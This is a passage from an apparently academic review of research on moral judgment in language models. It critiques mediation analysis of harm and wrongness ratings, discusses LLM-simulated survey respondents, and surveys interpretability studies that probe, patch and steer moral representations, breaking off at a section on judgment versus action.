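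With 100 vignettes in each version, the 95% interval would run from about 0.27 to 0.73, so most researchers would report significant mediation. Adding vignettes would narrow the interval but would not correct the estimate.

For any amount of noise, the slope is

b = Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(u))

so less noise makes the error larger. If u and v vary from run to run, averaging ten runs of each vignette cuts their variance from 1 to 0.1. This is good practice for most purposes, but here it raises the share of the effect that seems to pass through harm from 50% to 91%.

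| Runs averaged per vignette | Noise variance | Indirect effect (ab) | Direct effect (c′) | True indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |

Imai and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to overturn the result. In the two regression equations, the indirect effect disappears if such a cause makes e₁ and e₂ correlate as strongly as the two ratings do within one version. That correlation is 0.50 in the first row of the table and 0.91 in the second. Few hidden causes are strong enough to overturn the second result, but a single impression of badness would be, so the researcher also has to consider which common causes are plausible.

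Swapping the two ratings doesn't help either, because harm and wrongness play the same part in the equations for M and Y. An analysis with wrongness as the mediator would also give 91%. The same figure can arise if the wrongness rating causes the harm rating. Suppose the tears raise wrongness by one point, and the model then bases its harm rating on its verdict, with a noise variance of 0.1. The standard analysis, with harm as the mediator, again gives an indirect effect of 0.91. This matters because dyadic morality itself predicts that condemning an act makes it seem more harmful.

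Fiedler, Schott and Meiser (2011), in *What mediation analysis can (not) do*, describe a common misunderstanding of mediation analysis. The analysis can estimate how much of an effect a mediator accounts for if the assumed causal order is right, but it doesn't test that order. The warning seems to have had little influence. Fiedler, Harris and Schott (2018), in *Unwarranted inferences from statistical mediation tests*, searched ScienceDirect for mediation analyses published in 2015 and found that in the vast majority, researchers considered neither another causal model nor another mediator.

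### What changes when a model gives the ratings

If a model rates harm and then wrongness in the same conversation, its harm rating becomes part of the prompt for the second question. The model then computes

P(wrongness rating | vignette, harm rating)

and the written number can affect the verdict directly. A similar problem exists with people, since, as *Mediation analysis revisited* warns, measuring the mediator first can change the outcome, and measuring the outcome first can change the mediator.

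With a model, a researcher can measure this influence by editing the conversation. They keep the vignette the same, change the model's harm rating from 3 to 6, and ask for the wrongness rating again. If the wrongness rating rises from 4.0 to 4.9, each extra point of written harm adds 0.3 points of wrongness. This is a real causal effect, but the cause is a number in the prompt, and a model that merely keeps its answers consistent would show the same effect.

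Asking the two questions in separate conversations removes this influence, but it creates a different problem if the researcher treats runs as respondents. For example, a model's verdicts might depend entirely on its internal estimate of harm, which is 3 when the patient sleeps on and 5 when the patient weeps. Its harm rating is this estimate plus noise, and its wrongness rating is the estimate plus one, plus unrelated noise. The tears therefore raise wrongness by two points, entirely through harm. The researcher collects 200 runs of each version and pairs the ratings by run number. The slope a is correctly 2. But the model's estimate never changes within a version, so the two ratings vary there only because of noise. The slope b is therefore about zero, and so is the indirect effect.

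An analysis across runs can thus give 0% when the true figure is 100%. If the researcher had asked both questions in one conversation, the influence of the written number could have made the indirect effect positive. Neither result depends on whether harm affects the verdict, because differences between runs aren't differences in how much harm the model perceives.

Perceived harm can vary if we analyse different vignettes instead. But vignettes also differ in motive, in whether someone breaks a promise and in how unpleasant the language is. Each of these could raise both ratings, and together they make up the term g in the counterexample. Analysing different models has the same weakness, where g is each model's response bias.

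### Being bothered and seeing harm

Moral dumbfounding is when people condemn an act but struggle to explain what is wrong with it. Researchers study it with stories about taboo acts, written so that the acts harm nobody. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports two studies that gave such stories to language models. In Study 1, GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5 were slightly more lenient than people usually are, and less inclined to say that someone should prevent the acts. Their wrongness ratings depended on how much an act "bothered" them, and perceived harm did not predict the ratings. In 1993, Haidt and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who moralised offensive acts.

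This could happen even if models condemn acts because they seem harmful. Stories designed to be harmless may all get low harm ratings, and ratings that hardly vary can't predict much. Suppose each point of harm adds half a point of wrongness, and all other influences together have a standard deviation of 1. If harm ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, harm and wrongness correlate at 0.60. If harm ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is only 0.15, although each point of harm still adds half a point of wrongness.

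The success of "bothered" as a predictor is also hard to interpret, because a model's statement that an act bothers it may be another expression of how bad the act seems overall. Suppose ratings of harm, botheredness and wrongness each equal this overall impression plus independent noise. The impression has a variance of 1, and the noise variance is 1 for harm and 0.1 for botheredness. If both ratings are used to predict wrongness, the slope is 0.83 for botheredness and 0.08 for harm. Neither influences wrongness in this example, but botheredness predicts it better because it is a less noisy measure of the same impression.

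The study's result counts against one of the hypotheses about harm, that a model condemns an act only if it perceives a victim. If a model clearly condemns an act it rates as harmless, perceived harm isn't necessary for condemnation. But a low harm rating for a story about such an act isn't evidence about how the model judges theft or assault.

When the acts vary more, ratings of harm and condemnation do rise together. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) used vignettes about harm, unfairness and impurity, including one in which a man eats his dog after a car has killed it. Versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 rated their agreement with five statements about each act. The researchers averaged the ratings for wrongness and punishment into a condemnation score, and those for harm and negative consequences into a harm score. In all three model families, vignettes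 with higher harm scores also had higher condemnation scores.

Tak and colleagues put each statement in a separate prompt, so an earlier harm rating couldn't influence a later wrongness rating. They also presented the answer options in both orders. The correlation between harm and wrongness ratings is therefore better evidence than one from a single conversation, but it supports only the prediction hypothesis, that acts rated more harmful are also rated more wrong. A general impression of how bad each act is would produce the same correlation across such varied acts.

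They also induced disgust in the models, either through the prompt or by altering the models' internal activations. Both methods mainly raised condemnation and left its link with harm largely intact. Tak and colleagues cite the proposal that disgust increases condemnation by increasing perceived harm, but they didn't run a mediation analysis to test it. Even a significant indirect effect would have been ambiguous, because inducing disgust could make acts seem worse in general and so raise both the harm and condemnation scores, as the tears do in the counterexample.

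### Simulated employees and false paths

The largest test of whether mediation results carry over from people to models comes from workplace psychology. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė started with a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, who answered 68 questions about their attitudes to organisational change, their engagement at work and their performance. Each of 37 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, then answered as 100 of these employees. The prompt gave up to 11 facts about each employee, such as age, education, sector and whether they were a manager, and the model answered all 68 questions in one response.

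In the human data, positive attitudes to change were associated with more engagement (a = 0.42), and engagement was associated with better performance (b = 0.39). The indirect effect was 0.16, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.24. Thirty-six of the 37 models also had a positive indirect effect, but the median was 0.42, far too large compared with the human result. Five models had effects between 0.69 and 1.19.

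The human indirect effect doesn't establish a causal path, because employees answered a single survey and nobody manipulated their attitudes or engagement. Any source of answers with the right correlations will reproduce the effect, even if the answers don't reflect anyone's attitudes or engagement. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė showed this with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates random answers with roughly the same distributions and correlations as the human data. Those answers produced almost exactly the same indirect effect.

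MiniMax-M3 came closest to the human figure among the language models, but this may have been luck, since the indirect effect among the 100 real people that the models imitated differed by about 0.15 from the figure for all 263. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also used simulated answers to fit the second mediation equation, which predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, and tested it on real people. An equation fitted to human answers explained 28% of the variance in other people's performance. The equation fitted to MiniMax-M3's answers predicted worse than guessing the average for everyone, as did the equations from 19 other models. Some of this error probably came from the level of the simulated answers, which averaged about half a point lower than human ones, rather than from the slopes.

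Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit also tested seven placebo paths, which are chains of three variables with no detectable indirect effect in the human data. They counted a path as fabricated if the models' indirect effect was larger than 0.10 in either direction and its interval excluded zero. The table gives the results for people, all 3,673 simulated employees together, and each model separately.

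| Path | People | All models pooled | Fabricated in pooled data | Models that fabricated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedication → willingness to support change → task performance | 0.04 | 0.13 | Yes | 10 |
| Beliefs about change → feelings about change → absorption in work | 0.09 | 0.22 | Yes | 20 |
| Feelings about change → counterproductive behaviour → willingness to support change | −0.03 | −0.03 | No | 6 |
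| Task performance → willingness to support change → counterproductive behaviour | −0.02 | −0.11 | Yes | 14 |
| Attitude to change → task performance → absorption in work | 0.02 | 0.08 | No | 17 |
| Feelings about change → task performance → willingness to support change | 0.01 | 0.06 | No | 5 |
| Beliefs about change → feelings about change → task performance | 0.05 | 0.23 | Yes | 4 |

The pooled results somewhat exaggerate the contrast with people. A sample of 3,673 can reveal effects that a sample of 263 would miss, so the human effect of 0.09 in the second row might be real. The simulated employees also aren't independent, since every model imitated the same 100 people. In the last row, the pooled effect is one of the largest, but only four models showed it when analyzed separately. That could be because 100 answers per model are too few to detect it, or because pooling mixes differences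 between models with differences between employees.

The results for individual models don't depend on pooling, and each model's sample was smaller than the human sample. The median model fabricated two of the seven paths, and GPT-5.4 mini fabricated six. If the paths were truly absent and the intervals accurate, a typical model would have fabricated none.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute much of the models' failure to overly coherent answers. On all four questionnaires, a general factor explained more of the items' common variance in the models' answers than in people's (58% versus 45% for work performance). If a model gives an imagined employee high marks for everything good because the employee sounds hardworking, the general factor plays the same role as G. All the scores will correlate, and indirect effects will appear between variables that have little to do with one another.

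A habit of agreeing with every statement doesn't seem to be the main cause of the over-coherence. The models agreed only slightly more than people did overall, and their answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they should, in all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked. They suggest that a model may reduce a detailed character to one trait, or reuse the same number for similar items within a response. They didn't test whether asking the questions separately reduces the over-coherence, but splitting the questionnaire into 12 parts changed the scores of the five models they tried, with average standardised shifts from 0.28 to 1.26.

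They also changed one fact about an employee at a time and ran the models again. Switching an employee between a managerial and a non-managerial job changed scores by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference between real managers and other employees. This is experimental evidence that the job affects the models' answers, but it doesn't show whether engagement mediates any of the effect.

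All of these models were playing employees, so the results don't describe their own views. None of the questions was about morality either. The problem may be worse for moral ratings, because "harmful" and "wrong" overlap in meaning more than engagement and performance do, so a general impression could easily influence both ratings.

### Designs that do better

Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005), in *Establishing a causal chain*, argue that psychologists overuse regression-based mediation and often treat it as the best or only test of a psychological process. They recommend experiments in many cases. In an experimental causal chain, one experiment tests whether the independent variable changes the mediator, and another manipulates the mediator to test whether it changes the outcome.

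In the nurse example, the first experiment would vary the tears and ask only about harm. The second would vary how much the patient suffers and ask only about wrongness. In one version, the noise of the nurse closing the diary wakes the patient, who then has a migraine for three days. In the other, the patient goes straight back to sleep. The nurse's motive and the invasion of privacy are the same in both. The researcher asks each question in a separate conversation, so no written rating can influence another. Because the second experiment varies the suffering directly, the researcher doesn't have to estimate b from existing differences between vignettes.

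The migraine might still make the story seem worse in general. The researcher can check this by adding a detail that makes the act worse without adding suffering, such as a promise to the ward manager never to touch patients' belongings. If the harm and wrongness ratings come from one impression of badness, the broken promise should raise both. If only the wrongness rating rises, the model distinguishes harm from badness, and the counterexample doesn't describe it. A rise in both would be harder to interpret, because it could also mean that the verdict affects perceived harm.

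Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, consider inference about mediators very difficult and describe three threats to mediation analysis that even experiments can't overcome. One difficulty is that effects can differ from case to case. Suppose that in half the vignettes the tears raise perceived harm by two points, but perceived harm doesn't affect the verdict. In the other half, the tears leave perceived harm unchanged, but each point of harm would add one point of wrongness. Multiplying the average of a, which is 1, by the average of b, which is 0.5, gives an indirect effect of 0.5, even though the indirect effect is zero in every vignette.

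This problem is easier to handle with language models. A model retains nothing between conversations, so the researcher can run both experiments on every vignette, estimate a and b for each, and average the products instead of multiplying the averages.

Using each vignette in both versions also improves the ordinary regression analysis. Subtracting one version's ratings from the other's removes g, the badness that both versions share. The researcher then checks whether the vignettes with the largest rise in harm also have the largest rise in wrongness. If the tears add exactly one point of badness to every vignette, the two rises vary only because of noise, and the false indirect effect disappears. But the tears may add more badness to some vignettes than to others. If the added badness has a variance of 0.25 and each rating has a noise variance of 0.1, the slope is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.2) = 0.56,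 and more than half of the effect would again seem to pass through harm.

Placebo paths can reveal such errors. A researcher could ask the model in a separate conversation how unpleasant the hospital seems, and use the answer as the mediator instead of harm. The hospital's unpleasantness shouldn't explain why the nurse did wrong, so a large indirect effect would suggest that the analysis is picking up a general impression. The placebo question has to be evaluative, because a question about the number of beds wouldn't reflect that impression. The placebo should also be about as reliable as the harm rating, because noise shrinks the indirect effect. In the counterexample, a placebo with a noise variance of 1 would have an indirect effect of 0.50, while a harm rating with a noise variance of 0.1 would have one of 0.91, although neither affects the verdict.

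Even a good experiment of this kind changes perceived harm by changing the story, so a model that does nothing more than predict people's ratings well could give the expected answers. To rule this out, a researcher would have to change the model's own estimate of harm while keeping the text the same, which requires access to the model's internal states.

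## Does the inside of a model show harm driving its verdicts?

Mediation analysis of ratings can't show whether harm drives a model's verdicts. A more direct test is to change the model's estimate of harm while keeping the vignette the same. Psychologists can't do this with people, but it is possible in principle with a network, because researchers can record, replace and restore its every internal state (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*).

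Most of this research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because outsiders can't alter the internal states of a model that runs only on a company's servers.

### Reading a concept from hidden states

A network processes a prompt in layers, often several dozen. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and units called neurons then process the state at each position. The network computes its next word from the final state of the last token.

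To look for harm, a researcher can run many harmful and harmless acts through the model, average the hidden states of each group and subtract:

v = average state for harmful acts − average state for harmless acts

After scaling v to length 1, the researcher can score any new vignette by how far its hidden state h lies along v, which is the dot product v · h. The researcher can also find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether an act is harmful.

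A successful probe shows that the information is available in the hidden state, but the model may not use it. Laubrock tested six base models and their post-trained versions on whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Probes identified the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use that information in their answers.

The probe may also have found something other than harm. Harmful acts tend to be worse overall than harmless ones, and people describe them in different words, so a direction that separates the two groups could reflect either of these differences.

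### Replacing, removing and adding

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model gives the nurse's act a rating of 4 when the patient sleeps and 6 when the patient weeps. The researcher saves the output of one attention head from the weeping version, then runs the sleeping version with that saved output replacing the head's normal output. If the rating rises to 4.5, the head's output is enough to move the verdict a quarter of the way to the weeping version's rating. But the head might be passing on an estimate of suffering, a general signal of badness or the presence of the word "weeps".

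Removing a direction, also called ablation, tests whether the model needs it:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

If the verdict hardly changes, the model may not use the direction v, or it may hold the same information elsewhere. If the verdict changes, the researcher still has to check that v represents only harm.

Steering adds the direction instead:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. A change in the verdict shows that the direction can influence it, but the model may not normally use that direction to reach its verdict. A strong enough push in a random direction can also change an answer, so researchers need random directions for comparison.

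A simplified example shows how removal and steering can mislead. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one for general badness and one for harm, and the verdict equals the first. Harmful acts are also worse overall, so on average they exceed harmless acts by 3 in badness and 4 in harm. Scaled to length 1, the apparent harm direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the nurse's act has the state (5, 5), its score on this direction is 7, and removing the direction gives

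(5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

Removing the direction lowers the verdict from 5 to 0.8, although harm has no influence on the verdict. Steering with α = 2 raises it to 6.2, which is equally misleading. The problem disappears if the researcher builds the direction from acts that are equally bad but differ in harm. The direction is then (0, 1), and removing it leaves the verdict at 5.

### Fourteen models and three readings

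In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) report the most thorough test of what "moral" components respond to. They studied seven base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and an instruction-tuned version of each. They began with prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". An attention head that changes the answer could be responding to moral content, to any judgment of conduct against a norm, moral or not, or just to the word "morally".

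To separate these readings, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases, one better and one worse, that differ by only one to three tokens. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and 227 met the inclusion criteria.

| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Another norm (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence) | 107 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
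| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the pairs about other norms 0.2. Each phrase appeared in one prompt ending in "is morally" and another ending in "is". Both prompts began with the same two sentences, which called a sunny day good and a flat tire bad, to encourage an evaluative answer.

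Liga and colleagues scored an answer by adding up the model's probabilities for 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those for 14 negative ones. They then ran the worse version of each pair with one head's output copied from the better version, and repeated this for every head. To compare pairs, they divided the size of each head's effect, ignoring its sign, by the sum of these sizes across all heads for that pair. If a model had three heads with effects of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, their shares would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

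Without this step, most heads can appear to respond specifically to moral content. In one small Llama model, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on an earlier set of moral pairs than on neutral ones. But the neutral prompts also had different endings and answer words from the moral prompts. When Liga and colleagues instead used non-moral norms with the same ending and answer words, the average effect was nearly the same for moral and non-moral pairs.

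They used 73 earlier moral pairs to choose the ten heads in each model that looked most moral, then tested those heads on the new pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about other norms (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). If the heads were specific to morality, both ratios should have been clearly above 1.

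The word "morally" can't explain the heads' role either. Without it, the chosen heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads. Replacing the chosen heads' output with its average weakened the preference for the better phrase with every prompt. The table gives the median loss across the 14 models.

| End of the prompt | Loss on moral pairs | Loss on other norms |
|---|---|---|
| "is morally", after the two opening sentences | 23% | 28% |
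| "is", after the two opening sentences | 18% | 21% |
| "is" alone | 24% | 22% |
| "is socially" | 37% | 35% |
| A question asking whether the act is good or bad | 30% | 35% |

Removing ten random heads typically caused a drop of a few percent at most. Liga and colleagues also used 400 short moral scenarios from ETHICS, an existing collection. Removing the chosen heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

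These heads are therefore part of a mechanism for judging rudeness and careless reasoning as well as cruelty. Their role also extends beyond conduct. Liga and colleagues added pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms. Their share was somewhat lower for descriptions of things, such as the harvest, but still four times that of random heads.

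The result depends partly on how the model answers. When Liga and colleagues presented the two phrases as options A and B, only about half of the models were damaged more by removing the heads than by removing any of the random sets. What the heads compute is also unclear, since patching shows only that their output can change the score.

### What is specific to moral judgment?

Liga and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it, but the features that had separated moral prompts from neutral ones mostly responded to the prompt's final word. Neutral phrases ending in "morally", such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", activated them 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. When the prompt ended in "is" instead, their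 activation on moral phrases fell to 1%–33% of its earlier level. The autoencoders also captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so they may have missed features that respond to moral content.

The models nevertheless have information about which standard applies. When given a few examples and asked to complete "is a matter of", each model chose the same one of the five standards as the annotators in 81% to 92% of cases. A classifier recovered the standard from the output of the chosen heads 83% of the time. It did equally well with ten random heads, so finding information in a component means little by itself.

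To test whether this information affects the verdict, Liga and colleagues estimated a direction associated with moral words in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. Removing it, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. The effect on other pairs was smaller or absent. Information that a matter is moral therefore affects the verdict, but much less than the general mechanism does.

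Liga and colleagues tested the role of harm more directly, using 23 sets of matching pairs in which the same consequence falls either on other people or only on the agent. In one set, a driver leaves either a child's seatbelt or their own unfastened. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the preference for the better act was significantly stronger when others would suffer, and it was never significantly weaker. The models' answers therefore often depend on who bears the harm as well as on what the harm is. Dyadic morality would predict this, since it requires an agent who harms someone else, but so would a theory based on duties or consent.

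Liga and colleagues couldn't trace the difference to particular components. In four Llama models, removing the neurons that best distinguished moral from other pairs weakened the moral preference by 5% to 9%. In the matching pairs, removing them weakened the preference about equally whether the harm fell on others or on the agent. The neurons seem to respond more to the situation, such as a car ride without a seatbelt, than to its moral status.

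### Directions for moral foundations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for directions that correspond to the moral foundations. They compared hidden states for about 200 scenarios per foundation with hidden states for breaches of social convention or for the other foundations. Then they tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

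In all seven base models, each of the five directions separated posts about its foundation from comparison posts better than chance. Some of the separation was weak, with the lowest values only a little above 0.55 on AUC, a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Yu and colleagues also added each direction to the hidden state while the models answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the corresponding score rose or fell steadily with the strength of steering. Steering also changed answers about politics and general values in the ways that research on humans would suggest. But the MFQ-2 has no reverse-keyed items, so a direction that made a model more likely to agree with any statement would raise its care score too. A rise in that score is better evidence about care if the scores for other foundations stay the same.

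Yu and colleagues conclude that separate directions for different moral values support moral pluralism over theories based on a single dimension of harm. This doesn't follow, because dyadic morality is a claim about how people judge violations of these values, not about whether the values differ. A model could distinguish disloyalty from desecration and still use one estimate of harm to judge both. To test that, researchers would have to remove the estimate and see whether the model still condemned both acts.

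The comparison with social conventions is a useful control because it excludes anything common to all norm violations, but it doesn't control for severity. Cruelty is usually worse than wearing the wrong clothes to a wedding, so a direction from one to the other may partly represent how bad an act is.

To find out what the foundations have in common, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of six foundations in three OLMo models, using moral sentences and closely matched neutral ones. In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity between the six probes' directions was 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Probes for six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, had an average similarity of only 0.013.

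Reblitz-Richardson interprets the difference as a shared component specific to morality, relative to those concepts. But there is little reason to expect tense and topic to share a direction. A more demanding comparison would use several kinds of non-moral evaluation, such as good and bad meals, weather and workmanship. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study didn't test whether the shared component reflects morality or emotional charge in general. The choice of neutral sentences also affects the result. When all six non-moral concepts were compared with the same neutral sentences, their similarity rose to 0.53, above the moral figure.

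General emotional charge, rather than harm, could plausibly drive a model's verdicts. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) used short emotional stories to look for a positive–negative direction in 14 models. The direction closely matched human judgments in all six Qwen3 models and Mistral-7B, but matched less closely in newer Llama and Gemma models, and three older small models showed no detectable match. Such a direction can also affect answers. When *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed a positive–negative direction from each of three models, the models became less accurate at classifying sentences as positive or negative.

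There is less evidence about harm itself. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used patching on 42 matched pairs of requests in one model and found that the model's moral judgments drew on more than a single harm direction. The harm direction lay mostly outside the directions for moral content.

### Rules and consequences

A model that judges acts by their harm should take their consequences into account. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) compared questions that asked whether an act was acceptable given a rule with questions that asked about its outcomes. The three models came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Shi balanced acceptable and unacceptable acts, so a direction in the models' activations that separated the two types of question couldn't simply be a direction for the verdict.

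Shi found separate directions for the type of question and the verdict in all three models. In the Qwen model, adding the question-type direction changed the log-odds of "acceptable" by an average of 1.7, compared with 0.6 and 0.8 for two random directions. Removing either the question-type or the verdict direction had almost no selective effect, so Shi doesn't claim that the models need them.

The direction may also depend largely on wording. On 32 newly written questions, a probe identified the type of question 59.4% of the time, while a list of keywords did so 75% of the time. With so few questions, the probe's 95% interval runs from about 42% to 75%, which includes chance accuracy. On prompts that favoured neither rules nor consequences, a model's position along the direction was unrelated to the type of reasoning it gave. Shi therefore describes the result as sensitivity to how a question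 is asked, which is a weaker claim than that the model itself reasons from rules or consequences. The result is even weaker evidence about harm, because a model can recognise a question about outcomes without estimating how bad they are.

### When moral badness affects grammar and prices

If a model has one general sense of good and bad, moral content might affect its nonmoral judgments. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested this with 17 acts, ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine. Each act had four versions with different numbers of grammatical errors and another four that mentioned a cheap or expensive object in the background. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated across these sentences (r = 0.05).

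Moral content affected many models' ratings of properties such as grammar. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about using retirement savings to provide clean water. The table shows how closely several models' ratings followed the property they were supposed to rate and people's moral ratings.

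| Model | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Price ratings with actual prices | Price ratings with human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

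The closed models, in the last two rows, separated morality from grammar but not from economic value. The economic value results are harder to interpret, because Cho and colleagues compared them with retail prices instead of human ratings. A person who is asked for the economic value of a sentence about a kidney donation and a watch might reasonably think of the donation rather than the watch.

Cho and colleagues then intervened on a moral direction in three open models. Removing it once had no reliable effect, so they reversed it by subtracting it twice. In Qwen2.5 7B, this reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to as low as 0.68. The correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings moved closer to people's. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, didn't change.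 Moral information had therefore been interfering with its price and grammar ratings.

If moral badness can lower a model's rating of grammar, it could easily raise the model's rating of how harmful an act is, because harm is much closer in meaning to badness. Asking about harm and wrongness in separate conversations wouldn't prevent this, because the model mixes the two within each answer.

However, the influence was mostly in one direction. Grammatical errors and cheap objects hardly affected the models' moral ratings. If every answer relied on a single scale of goodness, the effects would have gone both ways, so the models must represent some of these values separately.

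### Harm or general evaluation?

A general evaluative pathway doesn't rule out a role for harm. At least two arrangements fit the evidence:

vignette → estimate of harm → general evaluation → verdict

vignette → general evaluation → harm rating and verdict

In the first case, harm is a mediator that feeds into a general evaluation the model also uses for manners and evidence. In the second, the harm rating is a by-product. The heads Liga and colleagues chose would behave similarly in both cases, because they belong to the general evaluation. These heads attend more than the average head to the words that differ between the two phrases, but the hidden states at those words might already contain an estimate of harm by then.

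The study's moral pairs can't settle the question either, because they mix harm with fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty. The study shows that moral judgment shares most of its known mechanisms with other evaluations, but it doesn't compare harm with other reasons for a moral judgment.

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) propose that the internal features carrying ethically relevant information should cause the model's moral conclusions, and should still do so when the wording changes. To test this, they call for interventions, matched non-moral controls, real paraphrases, repeated answers and human checks of what each feature supposedly represents. Liga and colleagues meet much of this standard for general evaluation. None of these studies meets it for harm, because none changed a model's estimate of harm while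 holding its estimate of general badness fixed.

There is good evidence that small open models have a shared evaluative mediator, but little evidence that they have a harm-specific one. This difference partly reflects what researchers have tested, but it still makes general evaluation the better default explanation when a model's harm and wrongness ratings rise together.

### From small open models to the strongest ones

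Liga and colleagues found the same organisation in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning, so the result is less likely to be specific to one model. But they gave the instruction-tuned models plain text to complete, without the chat format those models normally use, and measured only the next word.

Post-training can also change how a model uses information it already has. In Laubrock's study, it improved several models' answers about negated statements but on average made models worse at telling human-written from AI-written texts. Yu and colleagues found that its effect on steering depended on the model family. The same relative amount of steering moved questionnaire scores two to four times as much in base Qwen models as in their instruction-tuned versions, but instruction tuning made steering more effective in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A pathway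 found in one family may therefore work differently in another, even if both contain the same information.

In Cho and colleagues' data, a model's number of parameters was almost unrelated to how strongly it mixed moral value with grammar or price. The closed models may have kept moral value out of their grammar ratings because their networks separate the two better, or because a later correction removed its influence. Cho and colleagues suspect a correction, because embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn text into lists of numbers, still mixed the two.

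When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its verdict on the nurse may depend on hundreds of words it has just produced, including a statement about who suffered, so changing a hidden state just before the verdict would test only the last step. To find out whether harm drives the verdict, a researcher would have to intervene while the model is still reading the vignette, let it reason again from there, and repeat this many times.

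## Do a model's stated judgments predict what it does?

Most of the evidence so far compares a model's answers with other answers, and a model could pass these comparisons just by predicting people's ratings well. Criterion validity, by contrast, is how well a score predicts something outside the questionnaire that it should predict, such as job applicants' later performance.

The natural criterion for a moral construct is behaviour. If a model rates the nurse's act as harmful and wrong, a hospital would want to know whether the same model would help a nurse get access to a patient's private papers. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 for hypocrisy by comparing their answers on two instruments based on moral foundations theory. Such a comparison can reveal contradictions between a model's answers, but it can't show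 whether the model would act on them.

### What a gap between judgment and action means

People often do things they consider wrong. Someone who cheats on a tax return may believe that cheating is wrong, so the cheating doesn't show that a questionnaire measured their opinion incorrectly. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes the relation between judgment and action as the central empirical problem in this part of moral psychology since Blasi's 1980 review.

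Judgments and choices can also differ because they answer different questions. In *Discrepancies between judgment and choice of action in moral dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues had 240 people respond to 24 dilemmas, either by judging ("Is it acceptable to") or by choosing ("Would you do"). A parent could answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second without contradiction if breaking a rule would save their child. Even the second question only asks people to predict what they would do, and they may be wrong.

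A better test of validity is whether differences in judgment correlate with differences in action. Suppose two models rate how wrong three acts are, and users then ask both models many times for help with each act.

| Wrongness rating (1 to 7) | Model A helps | Model B helps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 70% |
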